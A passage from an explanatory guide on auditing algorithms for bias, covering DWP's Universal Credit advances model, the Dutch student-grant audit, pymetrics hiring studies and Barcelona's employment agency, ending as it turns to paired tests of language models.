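In the third row, by contrast, the gap is certainly real, and 2,500 more women would have got an interview at the men's rate, yet the ratio passes the four-fifths rule. The auditor therefore has to judge the size of the effect separately from its statistical significance. Reporting the difference in percentage points as well as the ratio helps, because 35% against 50% and 0.35% against 0.5% both give a ratio of 0.70.

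Finally, the auditor writes a report. Outsiders can check the result only if the report includes the counts behind every rate, the intervals, the number of people whose group was unknown, and the standard for deciding that a gap is too large.

### How DWP checked its advances model

DWP's July 2025 assessment of the model that screens requests for Universal Credit advances is an unusually detailed public example of such an audit. The analysts used requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025, picking one at random for anyone who had made several. For each characteristic, they compared the other groups with the group that had the most requests.

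Each of the other groups had one ratio for referrals and another for how often staff upheld those referrals by declining the advance. For non-UK nationals, the referral ratio was 2.27 and the upheld ratio was 0.97. For people aged 55 to 65, the ratios were 2.80 and 0.58.

Of the 16 ratios in the assessment, 15 differ from 1 by a statistically significant amount, as expected with so many requests, but only ten are outside DWP's margin of 0.80 to 1.25. For example, the model referred people aged 25 to 34 slightly more often than the comparison group. Their ratio of 1.13 differs significantly from 1 but is within the margin.

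The age gap looks smaller when the comparison group is people aged 35 to 44 than when it is people aged 25 to 34. Compared with the rate for people aged 35 to 44, staff upheld referrals 1.22 times as often for people aged 25 to 34 and 0.58 times as often for people aged 55 to 65. Staff were therefore less than half as likely to uphold a referral of someone aged 55 to 65 as one of someone aged 25 to 34 (0.58 ÷ 1.22 = 0.48).

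DWP does not combine its two ratios, but combining them shows which groups bear more of the burden of checks that end in approval. The share of a group that the model referred and staff then approved is the group's referral rate multiplied by (1 − the share of its referrals that staff upheld). If staff upheld 30% of referrals in the comparison group, they upheld 17.4% of those for people aged 55 to 65 (0.58 × 30%). People in that age group would then have been 3.3 times as likely as the comparison group to go through a check that ended in approval (2.80 × 0.826 ÷ 0.70).

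| | Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | Aged 55 to 65, compared with 35 to 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Referred | 2.27 | 2.80 |
| Referred, then declined | 2.20 | 1.62 |
| Referred, then approved, if staff upheld 30% in the comparison group | 2.30 | 3.30 |

The 30% is an assumption, because DWP has not published the real figure. Whatever the real figure is, the value in the bottom row is at least 2.27 for non-UK nationals and 2.80 for the older group. So even though referrals were equally reliable, honest non-UK claimants faced more than twice as many unnecessary checks, relative to their numbers, as honest UK claimants.

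DWP also leaves out the referral rates, but its ratio of 49.24 for people aged 66 and over limits how high they could be. No group's rate can exceed 100%, so the rate was at most 2.03% (100% ÷ 49.24) for people aged 35 to 44 and at most 5.7% for people aged 55 to 65. The gap between these two groups was at most 3.7 percentage points.

This ceiling also shows a weakness of the four-fifths rule, which is that when an outcome is rare, the result can depend on whether an organisation counts that outcome or its absence. DWP counted referrals, and the ratio of 2.80 is far outside the margin. If it had counted requests that the model did not refer, the ratio for people aged 55 to 65 would have been at least 0.96 (94.3% ÷ 98.0%), well inside the margin. Counting referrals is the better choice here because the referral is the possible harm, but an organisation that wanted a reassuring result could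 count non-referrals instead.

### What DWP and its critics made of the results

DWP concluded that it was still reasonable and proportionate to use the model. The department plans to repeat the analysis after the promised retraining to see whether the disparities by age and nationality have shrunk.

The assessment is inconsistent about nationality. Its results section describes referrals of non-UK nationals as equally likely to be upheld, which matches the ratio of 0.97, but its conclusion lists non-UK nationals among the groups whose referrals were less likely to be correct. Retraining may be sensible either way, but the aim would differ. DWP needs more accurate referrals for older claimants, while for non-UK nationals it has to decide whether a much higher referral rate is acceptable when the referrals are about as accurate as everyone else's.

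DWP also argues that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request can resemble honest requests from a particular group. That could explain why the model refers a group often, even if its real members don't cheat more. It does not explain the result for people aged 55 to 65, because staff upheld fewer of these referrals. They should have upheld more if many fraudsters were posing as older claimants.

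Critics question whether the model achieves enough to justify these disparities. In a letter to MPs, DWP's most senior official put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff declined after a referral (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The National Audit Office estimates the savings at £4.4 million since May 2022 (*DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*). By comparison, DWP paid £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–2025 alone.

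*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, questioned whether the tool was proportionate given the savings figure. The declined requests amount to about 2,300 a year, equivalent to less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–2025. DWP did not tell Trendall whether the savings exceeded the cost of building and running the model. Big Brother Watch goes further and wants DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. That would rule out the advances model at least until someone explains the figures for older claimants.

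Schofield replies that DWP's controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud than the model has caught directly. In its 2020 report, the National Audit Office estimated advances fraud at £100 million to £150 million over 18 months, while DWP's estimate for 2024–2025 was between zero and £60 million. The model may have caused some of the fall, for example by deterring people from trying. But Schofield also says that DWP has no programme of random checks to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests. DWP infers the total from its wider fraud statistics, and the definition has changed since 2020, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the fall is due to the model.

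An organisation defending indirect discrimination has to show that its method is proportionate, so the savings affect whether it can justify a disparity. The same disparity is harder to defend in a tool that prevents £1.6 million of fraud a year than in one that prevents £50 million.

### The closed inquiry and the search for newer figures

The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights, also examined the model and closed its inquiry on 6 August 2026 without further action (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). After meetings that included a site visit and classified information, it was satisfied that the safeguards were effective and that the EU citizens it protects were at no greater risk of disadvantage from the model.

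That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because much of it rests on DWP's assurance that nationality is not an input. The model could still use proxies for nationality, and DWP's own figures show that it refers foreign nationals more often. The IMA may have had other reasons in the classified material. The ratio of 2.27 also combines all foreign nationals, so the ratio for EU citizens could be lower or higher. Publishing the ratio for EU citizens would have settled the matter better than an assurance.

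There is little newer public evidence. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee on 3 September, concerns an assessment of the model's effectiveness, not its fairness. In October, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. DWP gave none of these figures. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records DWP's reply that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation".

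The word "directly" matters because the advances model refers requests to staff who review them before payment, and DWP may not regard that as a fraud investigation. The answer does not mean that DWP has stopped using the model or show whether retraining reduced the disparities.

The question will soon matter to more people. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that DWP had one machine learning model in use and four in development or testing by October 2025. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 DWP was testing a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review. DWP says staff will make all the decisions, as with the advances model.

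### The outcome test and averages

DWP's second ratio is a form of the outcome test, which economists devised to look for discrimination in decisions such as lending and police searches. If officials search one group on weaker suspicion than another, they will find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. A lower success rate therefore suggests that the group faces a lower threshold for being searched. Auditors like the test because they can run it without information about people who were not searched.

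But a success rate is an average over everyone the officials search, so the outcome test has the same inframarginality problem as comparisons of error rates. Suppose the benefit office knows each claim's true risk of being invalid and checks 100 people in each group.

| | Threshold | People checked | Invalid claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 90 with a risk of 25%, 10 with a risk of 75% | 30 |
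| Group B, same threshold | 20% | 50 with a risk of 25%, 50 with a risk of 75% | 50 |
| Group B, lower threshold | 10% | 60 with a risk of 10%, 40 with a risk of 60% | 30 |

In the first two rows, the office holds everyone to the same standard, but the outcome test suggests discrimination against group A because only 30% of checks in group A succeed, compared with 50% in group B. In the last row, the office discriminates against group B by checking people with a 10% risk whom it would leave alone if they were in group A. Yet the success rate is 30% in both groups, so the test does not detect the discrimination.

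DWP's ratio of 0.97 for non-UK nationals is therefore weak evidence that they face the same standard as UK nationals. The ratio of 0.58 for people aged 55 to 65 also doesn't prove that they face a different standard. DWP presumably applies one threshold to every score. If so, either the scores overstate the risk for older people, or the scores are right and more of the older people referred are only just above the threshold. Retraining the model on better data could correct overstated scores, but it might do little if the scores are already right.

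DWP could find out which it is by looking only at requests that scored just above the threshold. If staff uphold these equally often for every age group, the scores probably mean the same thing for everyone, at least near the cut-off. If they uphold a smaller share for older people, the model overestimates their risk. This comparison needs more data because it discards most referrals, but the model scores about a million requests a year.

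### When staff decisions count as the truth

The outcome test also assumes that someone knows the right answer. In a police search, officers either find a weapon or they don't. DWP instead counts a referral as correct whenever a member of staff declines the advance, and staff can be wrong.

Suppose the model refers 200 UK nationals and 200 non-UK nationals, and staff decline 60 requests in each group. All 60 declined UK nationals were committing fraud. Of the 60 declined non-UK nationals, 40 were, and the other 20 were honest people who could not get a document from abroad in time.

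| | UK nationals | Non-UK nationals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 200 | 200 | |
| Declined by staff | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Fraudulent | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |

The model's referrals are a third less reliable for non-UK nationals than for UK nationals. They look equally reliable when judged by staff decisions, because staff were too harsh on foreign claimants. If staff had been too lenient with them instead, the model would have looked less fair than it is.

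The error can spread to the model because DWP trained it on the outcomes of past requests. If staff used to decline one group's requests too readily, the model would learn to refer that group more often. If current staff did the same, their decisions would make those referrals look correct.

Because staff do not know which referrals came from the model, they are less likely to decline requests just because the model flagged them, but they may still have their own prejudices or misunderstandings. DWP could measure this by having a second member of staff decide a sample of requests without seeing the first decision, with nationality and age removed where the rules don't depend on them. It could also publish how often each group's declined requests succeed on appeal. Appeals are an imperfect check, since someone who needs money this week may not wait for one.

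The outcome test does not cover the cases that the model misses. DWP already has some data on them, because staff also review a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. With enough of these reviews, DWP could estimate the false negative rate for each group, but the July 2025 assessment does not report it.

The assessment uses this sample only for the claim that the model is 2.9 times as effective, and its description of the method is hard to follow. It describes combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample came from each group, its fraud rate would be at least half the rate among high-risk requests, so the model could not be more than twice as effective. DWP must have either weighted the results or sampled the same fraction of each group. Either could be sound, but the assessment does not include the counts that would show which method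 DWP used.

### When the groups are unknown

DWP tested only one protected characteristic, age, because it could calculate this from dates of birth. It asks claimants about other characteristics in an optional questionnaire, but analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people gave one, not counting those who chose "prefer not to say". Too few of the claimants whom the model referred had answered, so the assessment has no results for ethnicity, sex, religion or disability.

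DWP has results for nationality, couples and reported illness, which it says are neither protected characteristics nor proxies for them. Computer Weekly reported that DWP's February 2024 analysis found significant disparities for "all the protected characteristics analysed", which included disability, marital status and nationality. The newer wording is more careful about disability and marriage, since not every illness is a disability and not every couple is married, but it also lets DWP say much less about whether protected groups are affected.

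According to Trendall, Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then used this as an excuse. DWP's rule does have a good purpose, because people who answer questions about ethnicity may differ from those who don't, and a misleading figure about ethnicity and fraud could do lasting damage.

Suppose the model refers 1,000 people, 700 of them state their ethnicity, and 140 of those belong to an ethnic minority. If none of the other 300 do, minorities make up 14% of referrals. If all of them do, the share is 44%. With 600 answers and the same 20% minority share among them, the range is 12% to 52%. The second range is wider, but the first is already too wide to be reassuring, and there is no sudden change at the 70% threshold. An organisation below the threshold could publish the range and say how much depends on the missing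 answers. It could also try to get answers from a random sample of a few thousand claimants, which would be more useful than incomplete answers from everyone.

### Inferring ethnicity

Another option is to estimate people's ethnicity from other data. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with the ethnic mix of their neighbourhood. Suppose group B makes up 10% of the country, 50% of people with a certain surname and 30% of residents in a certain area. For someone with that surname who lives in that area, the surname alone gives odds of 1 to 1 of belonging to group B. The odds for residents of the area are 3.86 times the national odds ((0.3 ÷ 0.7) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9)), so the combined odds are 3.86 to 1, a probability of 79%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

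The estimates of group membership are meant for measuring group averages. They will be wrong about many individuals, and those errors can hide a disparity. Suppose a system flags 20% of the 500 people in group A and 40% of the 500 in group B, a ratio of 2. If the method assigns a random fifth of each group to the other, the apparent rates are 24% and 36%, and the ratio drops to 1.5.

Mistakes that are not random can do the reverse. People in group B who live in mostly group A neighbourhoods are the most likely to be misclassified. If they are also richer and rarely flagged, the people the method correctly places in group B will be flagged more often than the group as a whole. Auditors should use a sample of people who have stated their ethnicity to check how accurate the method is and whether its mistakes are related to the flags. Some people object to an agency guessing their ethnicity,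 even to protect them, and a list of guesses could be misused.

### Permission to use sensitive data

Organisations sometimes lack group data because they believe the law forbids them to hold it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the use of information on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not age or gender. The AI Act makes an exception where using such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that how this exception fits with the GDPR remains legally uncertain. A cautious agency may therefore still decide not to collect the data.

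Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has an exception that allows organisations to process sensitive data to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has difficulty getting people to answer an optional question about ethnicity, which no change in the law would solve. Someone asking the state for an urgent loan has little reason to trust that answering will help them.

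An organisation can sometimes measure bias without holding demographic data on individuals. In the Netherlands, auditors of a student grant algorithm got group totals from the national statistics office, which already records where people and their parents were born.

### The Dutch student grant audit

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, gave risk scores to more than 350,000 students to help it find people who were wrongly receiving a grant. The algorithm was a simple set of rules that gave students higher scores if they were in vocational education, were young, or lived close to their parents. Ethnicity was not an input, but together these three inputs put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage for over a decade before anyone noticed. The government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination and set aside €61 million in compensation.

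Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, first examined the rules in 2023 using the statistics office's totals. Holstege and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on students' backgrounds. They analysed 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019, and used the statistics office's totals only afterwards, to check the result.

The tool uses clustering, which sorts people into groups with similar characteristics. The auditor first chooses a measure to compare, in this case whether the algorithm rated a student high-risk. The tool starts with everyone in one cluster and splits it in two. It then splits the cluster in which this measure varies most, and repeats this step for a set number of rounds.

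Suppose the algorithm rates 200 of 1,000 students high-risk. The first split separates 400 mostly vocational students, 35% of whom are rated high-risk, from 600 others, 10% of whom are. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no measure is √(p × (1 − p)), which is 0.48 in the first cluster and 0.30 in the second, so the tool splits the vocational cluster next. This split might separate 150 students living near their parents, 120 of them rated high-risk, from 250 living further away, 20 of them rated high-risk. The auditor now has a cluster in which 80% of students are rated high-risk, compared with 9% of all other students.

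A search like this will always find some cluster with a higher rate, even in random data. Holstege and colleagues therefore form the clusters on one part of the data and test them on another. They also apply the Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests rises. With ten clusters, for example, a difference must be significant at the 0.5% level instead of the usual 5%. In their simulations, the two steps together prevented the tool from reporting differences that did not exist.

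In DUO's data, the cluster with the most bias had more vocational students, more students living near their parents, and more students aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. The tool found this cluster without data on students' origins, and the official totals showed that its profile matched that of the students with a non-European migration background whom the earlier audit had found to be at a disadvantage.

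Anyone who had read DUO's three rules could have predicted much of this cluster. The rules gave higher scores to vocational students and those living near their parents, so a search for high-scoring students was bound to find many of them. The tool would be more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, such as Rotterdam's, where nobody can see from the code which combinations of characteristics lead to a flag.

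The method also doesn't explain what the clusters represent. Recognising this one as an ethnic disparity required the statistics office's data, or someone who knew which students tend to live at home and study for a trade. An agency that finds no disparity can't rule out bias either, because a group whose members have little in common in the data may be spread thinly across every cluster. Holstege and colleagues therefore offer the tool as a starting point for experts, who still have to decide whether a cluster corresponds to a protected group and whether the agency had a good enough reason to treat the cluster's members differently.

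## What do overall figures hide?

The Dutch clustering tool looks for groups that nobody recorded. Auditors can also miss a disparity between recorded groups if they combine different decisions into one figure. For example, an employer might use the same software to screen applicants for two jobs, and an auditor might combine the results.

| | Women who advance | Men who advance | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
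|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Job B | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 2.0 |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

The overall impact ratio is 1.0, but the ratio within each job is 0.5, with women disadvantaged in job A and men in job B. Women's advantage in job B does not help a woman who wants job A.

Combining figures for two jobs can also create a gap between men and women that exists in neither job. Suppose the software advances 60% of applicants for job C and 20% for job D, whatever their sex. If 80 men and 20 women apply for job C, and 20 men and 80 women apply for job D, it advances 52 men and 28 women, so the women's rate is 0.54 times the men's. Separate figures for each job would show that the software advances men and women at the same rate, but not whether a recruiter had steered women towards job D.

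### One vendor's results, job by job

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and employers usually reject the rest without reading their applications.

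Across all 1,746 positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, and the vendor's researchers had earlier reached the same conclusion. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

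| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| People who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-recommended group there | 11,513 (7.45%) | 29,320 (3.75%) |

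The percentages in the third and fifth rows are shares of all the group's applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but 26% is the share of applications, and it includes many that the software recommended. The 7.45% in the last row is a better measure of how many recommendations Black applicants lost.

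Grouping similar jobs together still hid much of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.80 threshold, although one in six of the positions tested had adverse impact against them. Architecture and engineering was the only job group in which the combined ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.80.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. The researchers think they have undercounted adverse impact as a result. The ratios could also be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't.

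### What the four-fifths finding does not prove

A ratio below 0.80 can start a legal investigation, but it does not show that an employer broke the law, since the employer can still argue that the screening is job-related. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the models identify good employees, and they did not see whom the employers hired. They also could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have met the same business need. Their results may not apply to software that screens CVs.

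The study does not establish what caused the gaps either. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), Bana said that behaviour in the games is probably a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone close to poverty may treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Training on current employees could add to the problem if most of them are from one group.

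The vendor's owner, Harver, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026). Its published defence is an audit for New York City's law on hiring tools. Pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* summarises the audit. In data from 2024, every reported ratio was at least 0.91. Black applicants had a selection rate of 59.0%, the highest of the racial groups large enough to compare. The vendor concludes that its assessments are fair, although the auditor did not certify the model as "bias-free".

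These figures suggest that something has changed since 2022, when Black applicants had the lowest rate of the four main groups. But they again combine applicants for every job, so the criticism still applies.

The vendor's better argument is that it trains each model under a constraint meant to remove bias. Outside researchers, whom it funded, checked seven models and confirmed that it had built in this constraint. But a model that passes on test data can still show bias among the applicants for a particular job if they differ from the people in the test data.

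### When many employers reject the same person

Testing each position separately still does not show what happens to someone who applies to several employers. pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models screened applicants for more than one employer. Someone who applies again may therefore not get a fresh assessment.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from the software. If the software had rejected applicants independently for each position at the average rate of 42%, only about 3% would have received none (0.42⁴). Bommasani and colleagues repeated this comparison more carefully, using each position's actual rejection rate. For every number of applications, they found more people rejected from all their positions than expected. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were rejected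 from all ten.

An excess over chance does not prove that sharing a vendor harmed anyone, because ten independent recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. The researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. That comparison is less convincing because the economists had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would make independent recruiters agree.

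When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But in a simulation where people applied to a realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute that a shared algorithm excludes more people. If three candidates compete for two jobs and both employers use the same ranking, the first employer hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. With different rankings, the employers still hire two people and leave one without a job. Before anyone knows the rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out either way. A single algorithm might also make discrimination easier to detect,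 because investigators would have only one ranking to examine.

This is a good reply to the claim that shared software raises unemployment, but it does not settle who ends up unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, sharing one would certainly exclude a group, while using several might not. If no algorithm were that biased, sharing one would be safer. Whether employers should share an algorithm therefore depends on how biased the available ones are, which they can learn only by testing them.

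### Combinations of characteristics

A disparity can affect an intersectional group, meaning people who share a combination of characteristics such as sex and race, without showing up in the figures for either characteristic alone. In the following example, the software advances 40% of each sex and 40% of each race.

| | Women who advance | Men who advance | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
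| White applicants | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Both races | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

Black women and White men advance at 0.6 times the rate of Black men and White women, yet separate tests for sex and race would both give a ratio of 1.0.

The obvious remedy is to test every combination, but this soon produces groups too small to give reliable results. Suppose an auditor compares eight groups of 50 people, and the software has the same underlying selection rate of 50% for all of them. On average, the highest observed rate will be about 60% and the lowest about 40%, just by chance. The ratio between them is 0.67, and the gap would look statistically significant to someone who tested only those two groups.

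Such figures are easy to misread, as the pymetrics data show. About 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group, but the share for Black applicants as a whole was only 26%. The overall share is lower than both of its parts, probably because the researchers compared each group with whichever group did best in that position, and splitting race by sex created more groups that could come top. Overall, the software recommended 53.0% of Black women and 52.0% of Black men, so these results do not show that Black women faced an extra penalty for being women.

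### Losses at each stage

Most hiring processes have several stages, and small gaps multiply. If women pass each of four stages at 0.9 times men's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.66 (0.9⁴).

A later stage can also cancel an earlier gap. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, recruiters shortlist 250 men and 200 women for interview, and the employer hires 50 of each. The final figures are equal, although 50 fewer women got an interview. The employer hired 25% of the shortlisted women and 20% of the shortlisted men, which might mean that recruiters had held women to a higher standard.

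In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined a whole process of this kind at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send shortlists to employers. The data contained about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each matching a candidate with a vacancy. Galdón-Clavell divided the process into seven stages and identified what the agency could not check at each one.

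| Stage | What happens | What the agency lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | A procedure for spotting discriminatory requirements |
| 2 | The agency assigns it to one analyst | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3 | The analyst chooses search terms | A record of the terms |
| 4 | TalentClue searches its profiles | Access to the matching method, and a record of the filters used |
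| 5 | TalentClue returns some profiles | Information about the people it left out |
| 6 | The analyst picks a shortlist | A record of the reasons |
| 7 | The employer interviews and hires | Systematic data on the results |

The fourth stage is especially worrying, because analysts can filter candidates by sex and age and nobody can tell afterwards whether they did.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. Their hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result is uncertain because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions. An audit of final outcomes would probably have stopped at the hiring figures and missed the shortlisting figures, which were less equal.

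| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs but worse for jobs with higher pay or longer hours. In property and architecture, they made up 27.0% of candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. The minimum salaries of the jobs women were matched to were also lower than men's by an average of €1,147 a year, and they were lower in 15 of 20 sectors.

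The gap between women and men was largest among people aged 46 to 55, where analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men, a published ratio of 0.77. From the youngest group to the oldest, the ratios were 0.94, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.77, so the gap did not widen steadily with age, although Galdón-Clavell describes it as widening. The data included nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach or include older people, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

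### How far to trust the Barcelona figures

The most serious limitation is that the data did not include candidates' qualifications, skills or experience. If the men matched to full-time vacancies had more relevant experience, that could explain some of the gap. Galdón-Clavell also could not separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the candidate pool. The figures therefore show where the agency should look, but not that TalentClue is biased.

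Gender was missing from 24% of records, which would leave about 378,000 entries with gender recorded. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's totals of more than 240,000 each for men and women.

Some groups were also very small. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates, compared with 11.89% for men, a ratio of 0.295. They shortlisted ten of these entries, when the men's rate would have given 34. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but a few more cases could change the ratio a lot. The paper also reports that the agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers. This means little, because the agency forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates, and at that rate it would have forwarded one or two non-binary candidates.

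The results for candidates from outside the EU are weaker still. The paper reports 242 such candidates, with 0.077% forwarded to employers. That would be less than one person, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or refer to something else.

Galdón-Clavell made dozens of comparisons and reports no correction for multiple testing. At the usual 5% level, testing 20 sectors would produce one false positive on average, but the salary gap was significant in 12 sectors, far more than chance would explain. The gaps for mid-salary and full-time jobs had p-values below 0.001, so they would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests. Some doubt remains because the tests treat every entry as independent, although the same candidate can appear in many entries.

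### Drift

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate halved from about 18% to 9%. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the lower overall rate alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points. The gap fell further because the ratio of women's rate to men's also rose, from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. The reason for this improvement cannot be determined from the data, and the agency had no record of retraining the software or trying to fix the gap.

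A change like this is called drift. It can happen because different people apply, staff change how they use a system, the vendor updates it or the job market shifts. Even a change in the mix of vacancies is enough. Suppose the Barcelona rates for full-time and part-time jobs apply, and women and men are matched to the same mix of the two. If half of the vacancies are full-time, the overall ratio is 0.89. If 90% are full-time, it drops to 0.79, below the four-fifths threshold, although women's chances in each type of job are unchanged.

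In Barcelona, an audit would have found a large gap in 2017 but a small one in 2022. Galdón-Clavell therefore argues for continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits. Galdón-Clavell's organisation, Eticas, carries out audits and could benefit from more demand for monitoring, but the five years of data support the argument. The EU's AI Act creates a practical obstacle because it makes vendors responsible for monitoring high-risk systems after launch, while deployers hold much of the necessary data.

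Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. An employer that tests ten groups every month at the 5% level should expect about six a year even if nothing is wrong. It can reduce them by investigating only gaps that persist for several months, but it will then react more slowly to real ones.

Monitoring the recommendations alone will not show whether the software is rejecting good candidates. In the interview with Smith, Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. This is the same remedy as Rotterdam's random investigations.

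### Who chose the objective?

Even an audit that covers every job, group, stage and year may take the system's purpose for granted. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit which starts after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. Their main example is the American software that picked patients for extra care, which predicted the wrong thing well. They call the risk "bias laundering", meaning that a political choice becomes a technical target and is then presented to the public with an auditor's approval, even if nobody intended to hide anything.

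They want audits to answer four further questions:

- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider, including not automating?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contract, and can the organisation switch vendors?
- Who benefits, and who bears the cost of errors, delays and appeals?
- Can the people affected challenge a decision and get it corrected in time?

There is a reasonable case for keeping audits narrower. Two auditors can calculate a selection rate and agree on it, but they may disagree about whether a policy is legitimate, and neither has a mandate to overrule an elected government. Broad questions with no pass mark may also be easier to answer with reassuring paragraphs, as some of Canada's impact assessments were. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose adding their questions to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews instead of creating a new regulator.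 An auditor could then at least establish who made each choice and what evidence they had, leaving officials to defend the policy.

For pymetrics, the first question would be why a model should look for applicants who resemble current employees. An employer could equalise its recommendation rates for every job and still reject people because they play games differently from its existing staff. To justify that, it would need evidence that people who play differently do the job less well.

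## How are language models tested for bias?

Because language models read text, an auditor can submit the same application twice under different names and see whether the answer changes. This is a cleaner comparison than is possible with the games that pymetrics uses. Different people play those games, so an auditor cannot be sure how much of a gap in results comes from the software and how much from real differences between applicants.

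### The paired test

In a paired test, the auditor keeps the case file and the instructions fixed, changes only the name or the stated group, and compares the model's decisions or scores. Researchers borrowed the method from field experiments with fictitious job applications. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered employers' contact rate by 2.1 percentage points in the experiment on 108 American companies mentioned in the previous section.

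Suppose an employer asks a language model whether to interview each applicant. An auditor takes 200 old applications and runs each through the model twice, replacing the real name first with one typical of group A and then with one typical of group B.

| | Recommended with B name | Rejected with B name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended with A name | 90 | 18 | 108 |
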